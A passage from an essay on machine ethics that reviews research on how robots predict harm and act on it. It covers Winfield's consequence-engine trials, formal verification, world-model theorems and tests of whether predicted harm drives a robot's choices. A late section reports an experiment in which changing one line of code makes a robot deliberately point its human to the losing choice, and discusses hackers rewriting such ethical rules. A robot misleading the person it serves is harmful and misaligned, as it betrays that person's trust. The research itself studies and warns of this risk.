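This reply only partly succeeds. Since the theft and the merciful shooting have the same causal model, their equations are identical once the variables are renamed. A machine could distinguish the two cases only if its sensors or its training connected one variable to Bob's money and another to his life. Its utilities and defaults also come from people. The golf club and tip cases can have the same equations and utilities, and differ only in what Robin and the waiter can reasonably expect.

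But people also learn such expectations from other people. A European visitor who leaves no tip for an American waiter may not realise that he has harmed the waiter, and nobody would conclude that the visitor doesn't understand harm. He can find out from the waiter's face or from a friend, whereas a machine with a fixed default utility cannot discover that the default is wrong.

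## Predicting the consequences of each action

A machine with a good definition of harm still has to predict which of its actions would cause harm. Prediction matters so much in machine ethics partly for this reason and partly because consequences seem easier to compute than the other factors in moral theories.

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, compares consequentialism with deontology. A consequentialist machine must predict the results of its actions. Deontologists judge whether the purpose behind an action fits a code of duties, so someone would have to establish the machine's purpose by correctly attributing states of mind to it. Consequentialism also ranks the options from best to worst. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), this often gives programmers something definite to verify, which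 is that the machine picks the "least worst" option.

Virtues such as kindness seem even harder to program, since nobody has a formula for them. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes one attempt, using simulated care robots with adjustable "characters". Robots with different characters behaved differently when a resident kept snoozing an alert. The component that advised the robots also compared actions by a wellbeing score, so it still needed some estimate of consequences.

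Duties are harder to compute when they depend on an action's effects. A robot can obey "never enter the marked area" with almost no computing, and Weld and Etzioni's planner followed constraints of roughly this kind. But to obey "do not injure anyone", a robot has to estimate which movements would injure people.

*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) uses Daniel Dennett's scheme to explain what forecasting adds. "Darwinian creatures" adapt only by natural selection. "Skinnerian creatures" learn by trying actions and repeating those that work. "Popperian creatures" first test actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones. A Skinnerian robot would learn that a hole is dangerous to people only after someone had fallen in.

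### A robot with a simulator

The robot that Winfield and colleagues built in response to Wallach and Allen's sentence is Popperian in this sense. Its internal model is a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which it can run forward. The component that runs the simulation is the "consequence engine", and it works in a loop:

1. A tracking system reports where the robot and any other actors are and which way they are heading, and the simulation starts from there.
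2. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, together with what the other actors would do in the meantime.
3. An evaluator scores each simulated outcome for danger, separately for the robot and the human. A score of 0 means safe, 4 might mean a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probably fatal fall.
4. A rule selects the acceptable actions and passes them to the robot's ordinary controller.

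The controller can also run the robot without this machinery, but then nothing tests its actions in advance.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the loop with a robot that is moving towards a hole while a human approaches the same hole. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead Left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |
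| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead Right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand Still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |

The rule is:

IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, THEN allow the actions that are safe for the robot. ELSE allow the actions that are least unsafe for the human.

The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They aren't all equal, so the ELSE part applies and selects Ahead Right, which has the lowest score. The robot bumps into the human to keep her out of the hole. Without a human nearby, the rule would have allowed Ahead Left and Stand Still, and the controller would have chosen between them according to the robot's task.

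Winfield and colleagues note that this closely resembles Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

The rule works well when the human will fall whatever the robot does. All her scores are then 10, which counts as "equally safe", so the robot protects itself. But if her scores differ at all, the rule ignores the robot's own danger, so the robot would drive into the hole to reduce her danger from 10 to 9. The scores are also rough. A low-speed collision rates a 4, but it could break a frail person's hip. Replacing "least" with "most" in the last line would make the robot use the same forecasts to endanger the human.

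The table has no column for probability either. The engine simulates each action once and scores the result, so a certain fall and a probable fall both score 10. The robot could estimate the probability of a fall by simulating each action many times from slightly different starting positions and counting the falls, but this would take more simulation time, and the robot had little to spare.

### What happened in the trials

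Robot A, named after Asimov, was an e-puck, a small mobile robot used in research. In the trials, a second e-puck, H, took the place of a person. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. H could avoid obstacles with its infra-red sensors but couldn't detect the hole.

The engine ran every 0.5 seconds. The simulator ran at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each cycle. Winfield and colleagues chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which allowed the engine to test about 30 actions per cycle. In 10 seconds H would travel 0.7 metres and A at most 1 metre. The 30 actions were destinations on a 6 by 5 grid near the hole and A's goal.

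To score that many actions, they replaced the simple table with potential functions, which assign a number to every point on the floor and work like slopes. One slope drew A towards its goal. When the simulation showed that another robot was in danger, a steeper slope drew A towards that robot. They write that the steeper slope wasn't strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The forecast determined when A should go towards H, but the engine's makers had built in the preference for doing so, so the engine didn't discover on its own that this would help.

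In the first trial A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It avoided the hole every time. In the second trial H headed straight for the hole, and A left its route to move into H's path. In every reported run, H's own obstacle avoidance turned it away, so A never had to knock H aside. A then continued to its goal.

The third trial added another proxy human, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account of the work, breaks down the 33 runs:

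| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| A rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| A rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

A rescued at least one of the two robots in about 58% of runs. These successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes made the engine detect danger to one robot before the other. Winfield says that in the failed runs A "dithers". It starts towards one robot, turns towards the other almost immediately, and runs out of time, although it had enough time to save one.

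A had detected the danger to both robots in the 14 failures, so poor forecasting doesn't explain them. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of the rescue A had begun. Restarting helped when there was only one robot to save, because each new forecast corrected the errors of the previous one, but with two robots it allowed A to change course repeatedly.

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is reasonable if the choice is between a child and an adult. But engineers hardly need an ethicist to decide that the robot should finish a rescue it has started, and that rule would probably have saved somebody in most of the failed runs.

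### What came from outside the robot

Much of the robot's information came from outside it. A Vicon motion-tracking system located the robots by reflective markers on top of them. The experimenters gave A the hole's location. They also programmed the model of the arena beforehand, so A couldn't respond if the surroundings changed. The simulator, the consequence engine and the selection of actions all ran on a laptop that communicated with A over WiFi. A used its own sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles.

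Wallach and Allen wrote their requirement for machines working "untethered" from their designers, but this robot depended on equipment its designers had set up around it. A better onboard computer would remove the need for the laptop. Replacing the tracking system and the ready-made hole is harder, because the robot would have to recognise a hazard before it could simulate anyone falling into it. The trials show that a simple robot can act on forecasts about another moving robot in real time, which is all Winfield and colleagues claimed when they called the work a proof of principle.

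### Simulating the human as well

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to small humanoid robots called NAO. According to the simulation theory, thinking uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving, but without outward movement. For example, someone who wonders whether a shelf will hold a box imagines putting it there. Vanderelst and Winfield contrast this with earlier designs for ethical robots, which checked logical statements about an action against a set of rules.

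They put the simulation in a separate "Ethical Layer" that checks whatever the rest of the robot proposes. In principle, the layer can check a goal ("deliver the package to room 221"), a task ("open the door") or a single movement. To check a goal or task, it would work out which movements the goal or task would lead to.

The robot's model of the human included four assumptions: she walks in a straight line to a goal, is less safe the nearer she gets to a dangerous place, stops when she comes within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow her orders. To guess her goal, the robot compared the direction of her gaze with the positions of two tables, one of which the experimenters had designated dangerous. It then evaluated at most five destinations for itself: the two tables and three points along her predicted path. Vanderelst and Winfield defend this small number by citing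 research in which people seemed to weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

The simulation gave the human a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is her predicted final distance from the danger, in metres. The value is 0.5 at 25 cm and about 0.92 at 50 cm. When the value was 0.75 or lower, meaning she was predicted to end up within about 36 cm of the danger, her safety alone determined the action's score. When it was higher, the robot's own safety and any order from the human determined the score.

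Four experiments, with a second NAO playing the human, tested whether the robot's priorities followed Asimov's order. When nothing else was at stake, the robot avoided the dangerous table, but it went there when the human ordered it to. It intercepted the human when the human was heading for danger, and it delayed carrying out an order to do so. The robot also ignored small differences in score between options, which prevents needless switching. This might have reduced the dithering of 2014, but none of the four experiments put two humans in danger.

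The connection with human thought is looser than the title suggests. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that they built the simulation "in an ad hoc fashion", because cognitive scientists haven't worked out how people run their own simulations. The robot extends two straight lines and measures how close they come to each other and to a table.

The robot also had plenty of time. The second NAO walked at about 3 cm a second, less than half the speed of its rescuer. The Ethical Layer ran about once a second, so the "human" moved about 3 cm between forecasts. A real person walking at an ordinary pace would cover more than a metre in that time.

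### Proving that the engine chooses correctly

A few dozen successful runs can't establish what the robot will do in the next one. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rebuilt the consequence engine for a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system. This requires a finite world, so they replaced the arena with a 25-square grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

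The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues then proved a narrower statement for each of the two humans. If the robot believes that he is in danger and that there is a safe path to him, it never comes to believe that he has fallen in. They also defined correct selection to mean that the engine chooses an action it predicts will end with a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every alternative.

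These proofs are useful, but they are about the robot's beliefs. If the robot wrongly believes that the path is blocked, it can leave someone to fall without violating any of the statements. Bremner and colleagues accept that this limit applies to any system in an unpredictable world, writing that "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", only that it acts for the right reasons.

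Their own design adds two parts to the Ethical Layer. A planner generates possible rescues when somebody is in danger. Without it, an Ethical Layer that only vetoes actions could reject every harmful one and still let a person walk into the hole, if the rest of the robot never proposed a rescue. A recorder, like an aircraft's black box, logs the sensor data and the reasoning behind each ethical decision. They tested the system on real robots and verified that its decisions follow Asimov's laws. They describe it as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.

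### Models that the machine learns

All these robots used models that people had written. People can write a model of one hole or two tables, but nobody could write out everything that might injure someone in a hospital. A machine could instead learn how its surroundings behave. Researchers call the result a world model, but according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they use the term too loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

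In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition of a world model, as a model that estimates, within a bounded error, the probability that taking each action a in each state s will lead to state s′. Many successful agents have no component that makes these estimates. They learn directly which action to take, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued long ago that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent without such a component must still have learned a world model if it is general enough.

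"General enough" means that someone can give the agent goals made of many sub-goals in sequence, and that it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Write n for the largest number of sub-goals and δ for the shortfall, so that an agent with δ = 0.04 succeeds at least 96% as often as possible. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, and the error is at most:

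√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers an agent's predictions from its choices between bets, without examining its internals. Suppose someone wants to know what chance a robot assigns to slipping on a ramp. They give it a goal that it can achieve either by turning left and then crossing the ramp 20 times with at most k slips, or by turning right and then crossing it 20 times with more than k slips. A competent robot chooses the more likely of the two. With k at 0 it will turn right if slips are fairly common, and with k at 20 it must turn left. If, as k increases, it first turns left at k = 4, it is behaving as though the chance of slipping is about 4 in 20.

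In an experiment with a made-up world of 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents could complete longer sequences of goals, even though they failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

This seems to make Wallach and Allen's requirement easier to meet, because a capable machine would contain predictions even if its makers had not planned for them. But the conditions matter a great deal when the predictions are about harm.

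The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, that it chooses without randomness, and that the world has finitely many states and unchanging probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events. No action leads from a state in which a patient has died to one in which she is alive, so the theorem doesn't cover a world in which the machine can kill someone. A training simulator that restarts after each death might satisfy the condition.

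*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its theorem covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and agents that see only part of their surroundings. It also requires competence at far fewer goals. But it still assumes that every state can lead to every other, so it doesn't cover worlds where harm is irreversible, though an agent in such a world may still have a model.

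The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. For an agent with n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the formula allows an error of about 10 percentage points when an outcome has a probability of 50%, which still leaves a useful estimate. When the probability is one in a thousand, the allowed error is about 0.65 percentage points, more than six times the probability itself, so a model that treated the outcome as impossible would satisfy the theorem. Most serious accidents are unlikely transitions, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge a less than perfect agent need not learn.

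They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no world model. A robot could therefore be excellent at avoiding immediate collisions even if no one could recover any predictions from its choices.

The proof shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no conclusions about what the agent knows. They suggest extracting the model and using it to check the agent's plans for safety. This check would detect harm only if the model's states include the facts needed to identify it. For example, a model that perfectly predicts where every object will move can't be used to predict injuries unless someone can tell from the objects' positions who has been hurt.

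### Where forecasts go wrong

Winfield's chapter gives three reasons why a robot might misjudge an action. The robot may perceive its surroundings wrongly, the simulation may differ from reality, or the simulation may end before the harm occurs. Roboticists call the second problem the "reality gap". For example, a simulated floor has whatever grip the programmer gave it, so if somebody spills water on the real floor, the robot will wrongly predict that it can stop.

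He argues that these errors can't make the robot less safe than it would be without the engine. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is only more cautious than it needs to be. If the engine wrongly accepts an unsafe action, the robot could have taken that action without the engine anyway.

The argument holds for each error alone but fails when they occur together. Suppose the controller would have braked safely, but the engine wrongly rejects braking and wrongly accepts swerving. The robot then swerves into someone it would otherwise have missed. The ethical rule adds another danger, because under it the robot can choose an action that is unsafe for a human. If the robot wrongly predicts that a woman will walk into a hole, it may collide with her when she was about to turn away. Winfield's argument was about a robot that only protects itself from hazards, and it doesn't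 apply to one that intervenes.

People are the hardest part to model. Robot A assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, and corrected for small deviations by making a new forecast every half second. The designers also knew in advance how H would respond to A. A person who sees a robot rushing towards her might freeze, or step backwards into the hole. She may also be trying to guess what the robot will do, so its forecast of her depends on her forecast of it. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the model of the human need only match the robot's complexity and field of work, and they mention a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting her. This is plausible for lifting but less convincing for driverless cars, which they also list, because pedestrians behave in much more varied ways than patients being lifted.

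The further ahead the engine simulates, the fewer actions it can test in each cycle. With 300 seconds of simulation per cycle, A could look 10 seconds ahead for 30 actions or 60 seconds ahead for only 5. A more detailed simulation also takes longer to run. Winfield mentions a complex humanoid whose simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on workstation hardware, so in half a second it could have looked an eighth of a second ahead for one action. Faster computers ease this problem, but many harms take far longer than a minute to appear. A care robot that simulated 10 seconds ahead would detect no harm in handing over the wrong tablets, and a faster computer would help only if the robot's model also included the drug's effects.

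### Whether some consequences are impossible to compute

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* that some failures would remain even with perfect information. They lead up to this with variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens people on a track. In one, a villain is about to redirect the trolley towards some workers, and shooting her seems the only way to save them, but she is having a change of heart. In another, she is pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid. In both cases the shot would injure her needlessly, and no human or machine observer could have known this.

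In the final variation, all the information is available. The villain, apparently reformed, has written software to control the switch and hands over the complete code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train towards the workers, and release her otherwise. Englert and colleagues prove that no program can make this decision correctly for all possible software.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program A could always answer this correctly. Then someone could write a program B that takes another program's code and uses A to determine whether that program stops when given its own code. B runs for ever if A's output is yes and stops if it is no. When B is given its own code, it does the opposite of what A predicts, so a program that is always correct can't exist.

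To apply this to the railway, we can take any program B and write a switch controller that receives a signal of length n, runs B for n steps, and sends the train towards the workers if B has stopped by then and away from them otherwise. The controller always responds quickly, but some signal will cause a disaster if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge the safety of every such controller could therefore solve the halting problem.

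The mathematics is right, but it has little to do with the mistakes robots are likely to make. The theorem shows that no single method can check every program, but engineers usually need to check only one program, and they can write it to be easy to check. Dennis and colleagues did this with their consequence engine. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases "might or might not be rare", and that it is difficult even to define a typical case.

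A real switch controller also has a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite number of possible states. A checker could in principle go through them all, but often not in practice, since one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The obstacle there is the amount of computation, which simpler designs can reduce, whereas the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory.

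The story also leaves the robot no cautious option. Since it has to release an innocent engineer, holding her while in doubt counts as a moral failure. In real life, she could go home and the software could stay uninstalled until somebody proved it safe. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof that a computer can check. A program can always finish checking a completed proof.

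They present the theorem as support for banning autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a computer that checks railway signals, so it gives no reason to object to weapons in particular. More usefully, they warn that a government might excuse an unlawful killing by its machine as "provably" unavoidable. The theorem wouldn't justify that claim about any actual case.

The consequence engine avoids undecidability by predicting only whether a person will come to harm in the next 10 seconds, not whether she ever will, and a 10-second simulation always ends. It therefore misses any harm that comes later, which an enemy can exploit. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, which took effect only on a particular calendar date. A robot with a 10-second forecast would find nothing wrong until 10 seconds before that date.

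## Checking that the prediction is why the machine acts

A robot can forecast harm accurately and still choose its actions on other grounds. Wallach and Allen wanted a machine to select its actions "in the light of" its knowledge, so someone has to check that the forecast affects the choice. Watching the robot may not be enough, because one that brakes only to protect its bumper can look the same as one that brakes because it has predicted an injury.

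### Acting for a reason and acting in conformity with it

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even customers who wouldn't notice if he overcharged them. Honesty is a reason to do this, but he does it because a good reputation brings in business. His customers will discover his motive only if he gets a chance to cheat somebody without risking his reputation.

An agent can also act reasonably without having any view of its reasons. According to *two kinds of purposive action*, some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, but the agent cares only about the outcome, and its apparent concern with rationality is "entirely nature's doing". Others occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable and is aware of its reasons as reasons. When Winfield's robot blocks someone's path to keep her out of a hole, the action may well be reasonable, but that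 is because of how its designers built it.

Philosophers often set out the reasoning behind an action as a practical syllogism: I desire B, action A is a means to B, so I will do A. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) counts behaviour as autonomous action if it can be explained by reasons as well as by physical causes. Winfield's robot fits this pattern, since it "wants" the human to be safe and blocking her path is a means to that. But a thermostat fits it too, since it "wants" the room to be warm and turning on the heating is a means to that. So constructing such an explanation isn't enough, and someone still has to show that it is the true one.

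### When the meaning of a state explains behaviour

A thing can have a meaning and also have effects without the meaning explaining the effects. Fred Dretske's example, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had none. Similarly, a danger score of 10 in a robot's memory is physically a pattern of voltages, and the processor responds to the voltages, so it isn't obvious why it should matter that the pattern stands for a fatal fall.

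Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off behaviour, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger has that effect rather than another. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Dretske thought that people who explain behaviour by an agent's reasons always seek a structuring cause. A state's meaning explains behaviour if the state came to control the behaviour because of what it indicates.

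Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets this out as three conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

His example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because the pellets taste good, that state comes to cause pecking. The bird then pecks because it "thinks" there are red pellets in front of it.

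Winfield's robot fails the second condition because it never learned to respond to its danger scores. Its designers connected the scores to the selection rule. Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than design or evolution. Butlin mentions the reply that thermostats and plants would count as agents if design or evolution were enough, but he doesn't find it satisfying. He still grants Dretske the point and accepts that a full defence needs more.

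Dennett's objection looks right from the standpoint of safety, since learning can add a risk. Suppose a robot trains in a warehouse where everyone wears an orange vest, and it learns to stop when an internal state indicates orange. It stops for every person there, but the structuring cause of its stopping is the vest, so it may run over a visitor in a grey coat. An engineer could test for this by training a second copy in a warehouse where only half the people wear vests.

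According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics widely complained that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know how meaning matters each time a particular state causes a particular movement. This gap in his account matters to accident investigators, who want to know why this robot turned left on Tuesday, which the history of its design can't fully explain.

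*Dretske and the causality of reasons* also objects to Dretske's claim that a thermostat turning on the furnace because the room got cold "is like" a duke standing up because the queen entered. In Dutch, "because" can be *doordat*, which is for causes, in the thermostat sentence and *aangezien*, which is for reasons, in the duke sentence, and neither word fits the other sentence. The thermostat can't consider whether to turn on the furnace. The difference between the words is weak evidence about causation, since both could describe causes of different kinds. But the duke could have stayed in his chair to insult the queen, while the thermostat had no other action to choose. The consequence engine is somewhere between them, because it compares several actions but applies a fixed rule.

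### Being guided by the facts

The philosopher John Hyman holds that knowledge is the ability to be guided by the facts. If a skater knows that the ice in the middle of a lake is thin, that fact can be her reason for keeping to the edge. If she believes the ice is thin but it is actually thick, there is no such fact to be her reason, and we can say only that she kept to the edge because she believed the ice was thin.

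For a fact to guide a machine's action, the fact has to affect the machine's prediction, and the prediction has to affect the action. A robot whose sensor is stuck on "person ahead" meets only the second requirement. It stops because of its prediction, but even when a person is ahead, the person's presence doesn't cause the prediction. The delivery robot that forecasts collisions correctly, logs them and drives on meets only the first requirement. Nozick's tracking condition, that the belief would change if the fact did, tests the first requirement, but the second needs a separate test.

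John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that knowledge is also the norm for acting. When a choice depends on whether something is true, it is appropriate to treat it as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. Somebody who sells a lottery ticket for a penny because "it's going to lose" is almost certainly right, but the reasoning is bad because the seller doesn't know the ticket will lose. A weapon that treats "this isn't a hospital" as settled because the chance that it is one is only 0.05% may be making the same mistake.

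The norm can handle the flagged building that had a 16% chance of being a hospital. The weapon doesn't know that the building is a hospital, so it apparently can't treat that as a reason to hold fire, but it may know that there is a 16% chance, and that is reason enough. A machine therefore needs to know about risks as well as outcomes. Because the norm only covers what a machine should act on, engineers still have to find out what it does act on.

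### Changing only the predicted harm

In a discussion of Dretske, Lockery and Stich describe a man called Fred who walks into the kitchen to get a drink. Had he believed there was nothing to drink there, he would have stayed in the living room or looked elsewhere. This is why his belief helps to explain his walk. Nobody can reach into Fred's head and change that one belief, but an engineer can often do the equivalent with a machine:

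1. Record everything the machine had in memory when it made a choice.
2. Replay the moment unchanged and confirm that the machine makes the same choice.
3. Replay it again, but overwrite the predicted harm after the model has calculated it and before the selection rule reads it.
4. See whether the choice changes.

The engineer should change the prediction without changing the room. Filling in the hole would lower the predicted danger to the human, but it would also make the room safer for the robot and open a new route to its goal, so a change in behaviour could have several explanations. Because the engineer replays one recorded moment, the test also addresses the single occasion that Dretske's critics asked about.

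Winfield's example with four actions (Ahead Left, Ahead, Ahead Right and Stand Still) is simple enough to test on paper. The robot's own danger scores were 0, 10, 4 and 0, and its rule considered them only if the human's scores were all equal. Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| Change | Human's scores, in the same order | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 4, 10 | Ahead Right |
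| Ahead Right becomes fatal for the human | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Ahead Left or Stand Still |
| Every action becomes safe for the human | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Ahead Left or Stand Still |
| Ahead Left becomes safe for the human | 0, 10, 4, 10 | Ahead Left |
| Ahead Right becomes only slightly better than the rest | 10, 10, 9, 10 | Ahead Right |
| Ahead Right becomes fatal for the robot | 10, 10, 4, 10 | Ahead Right |

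In the second row, the engineer has changed a single number, the human's danger under Ahead Right, and the robot no longer goes to intercept her. The robot's choice therefore depends on the predicted harm. In the last row, the robot still chooses Ahead Right even though that action would destroy it, so self-protection doesn't explain the choice.

If every action gives the human the same outcome, the rule allows the same actions whether she is safe or doomed, because it depends on differences between the outcomes and not on how bad they are overall. An engineer who compared only the rows with four 10s and four 0s would see the predicted harm go from none to a fatal fall while the allowed actions stayed the same, and might wrongly conclude that the robot ignored harm. The row with a 9 could also mislead the engineer, because raising the score from 4 to 9 changes nothing but raising it to 10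 does. One test in which the choice stays the same proves little, so the engineer should try several values.

The test can also miss a cause when a second cause would have been enough. Suppose a car brakes if it predicts either an injury or a dent in the bumper, and it has predicted both. Removing the predicted injury changes nothing, because the predicted dent still makes the car brake. Simple definitions of harm have the same problem with pre-emption, and a similar remedy works here. The engineer removes the predicted dent and then changes the predicted injury. If the car brakes only when it predicts an injury, that prediction can control the brakes by itself.

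A positive result shows that the number called "danger to human" controls the robot's choice, and under which conditions. It doesn't show that the number is accurate, which the tests of prediction check, or that the robot cares about the human. In the last row, the robot chooses an action that would destroy it to spare her a fall. This would be heroic in a person, but the robot does it because of the word "ELSE" in a rule. The robot also doesn't understand why harm matters. It can't explain why a fall is worse than a delay, and it would score a hot stove as 0 unless somebody had given it information about burns.

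### One changed line

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed that a forecast does little to determine how it is used. The paper imagined a robot called Walter that helps its owner in a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Walter has X-ray vision, so it can point out the right cup and stop its owner when she is about to choose the wrong one.

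In the laboratory, two NAO robots, each 60 cm tall, played the owner and Walter in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two spots on the floor served as response buttons. Walter knew which button was correct, but the owner did not, and headed for one of them. About once a second, Walter extrapolated her path to guess which button she was going to, and predicted the result of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. The prediction assumed that she would go wherever he pointed.

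Walter's program then scored how well each action turned out for the human and for himself. Each score used the same formula as the earlier experiments with the Ethical Layer, applied to the final distance from the incorrect button. Somebody who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and somebody a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The program imposed the action with the highest value, provided that the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2. Only one line of code, which set the value of an action, differed between the three versions of Walter:

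| Version | Value of an action | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Her score | He does nothing | He points to the correct one and she switches |
| Competitive | His own score | He goes there himself and blocks her | He goes to the correct one and ignores her |
| Aggressive | Minus her score | He points to the wrong one and she switches | He does nothing |

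The aggressive version gains nothing by misleading her. It predicts what will happen to her just as well as the helpful version does, and it needs to. Knowledge of harm is as useful for harming people as for sparing them because, as Vanderelst and Winfield point out, causing harm effectively requires knowing people's weaknesses, preferences and desires, which a helpful robot will also need to know.

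The intervention test does not distinguish the helpful version of Walter from the aggressive one. If an engineer overwrites the human's predicted position so that she ends up in the same place whatever Walter does, all the values in both versions become equal, and he stops intervening. Both versions pass because predicted harm controls what they do. Only the competitive version fails, since its choices depend on the robot's own score. To tell the helpful and aggressive versions apart, the engineer has to check the direction of the change. If one action starts to look worse for the human, a helpful robot should become less likely to choose it.

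The 0.2 threshold also affects the test. Suppose every action is predicted to leave the human on the wrong button, and the engineer edits one prediction to leave her 10 cm away from it. Her score rises from 0.08 to 0.18, a difference below the threshold, so Walter does nothing. At 20 cm, her score rises to 0.38 and Walter acts. A tester who tried only the smaller change would wrongly conclude that the predicted outcome for her doesn't affect Walter's choice.

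Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is "hardly surprising", since they built the robot so that the evaluation was separate from the prediction. But they have "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, because manufacturers might exploit their customers, owners or technicians might choose bad settings, and, above all, hackers might turn a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. When Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) first reported the experiment in a preprint, they still advocated ethical robots and called for legislation to prevent misuse.

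The milder conclusion is better supported. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethical rules make a robot unusually vulnerable, because an attacker has to change only the few rules that control its behaviour. That is true of Walter. But a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will be even if it has no ethics beyond avoiding collisions, and someone who could reverse an ethical rule could probably reverse the avoidance too. Leaving out the ethics wouldn't remove the predictions that make the attack possible. Neither would Vanderelst and Winfield's suggested safeguard, in which a robot that can't authenticate its ethical rules carries on without them. In the 2016 version, a failed check disabled the robot, which seems safer for a robot assistant but not for a car in the fast lane.

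### Whether artificial agents act for reasons

A machine might act for reasons in some weaker sense without meeting Dretske's learning condition. Meeting the condition also might not be enough to make a machine an agent. Butlin argues in his 2022 paper that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, meets them because it learned to output "panda" when in a state correlated with pandas. But it pursues no goal, since its training supplied the correct label for each image and its outputs never affected which image came next.

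Butlin's own condition is that the learning has to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to do things because of what they lead to. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions, satisfies this. In one common method, called Q-learning, the system stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

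R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the machine has just received. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the most promising action now available, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Over many attempts, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

A system like this can learn to avoid injuring people without predicting injuries. In that case, engineers can't run the intervention test on it directly. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for a delivery and loses 100 for an injury. A fast route with a 5% chance of injuring someone averages 10 − 5 = 5 points. A safe route that loses 5 points for delay also averages 5. The robot stores only these totals, so it has no predicted injury for an engineer to change.

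Systems that use a model to look ahead are easier to test. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that learns one table of which states follow each action and another of the rewards in each state, then calculates the consequences of its options a fixed number of steps ahead. If the states distinguish injured people from uninjured ones, an engineer can edit the table of actions and resulting states so that a route no longer leads to an injury, without changing anything else. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), concludes that systems which learn by reinforcement and search forward with a model are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

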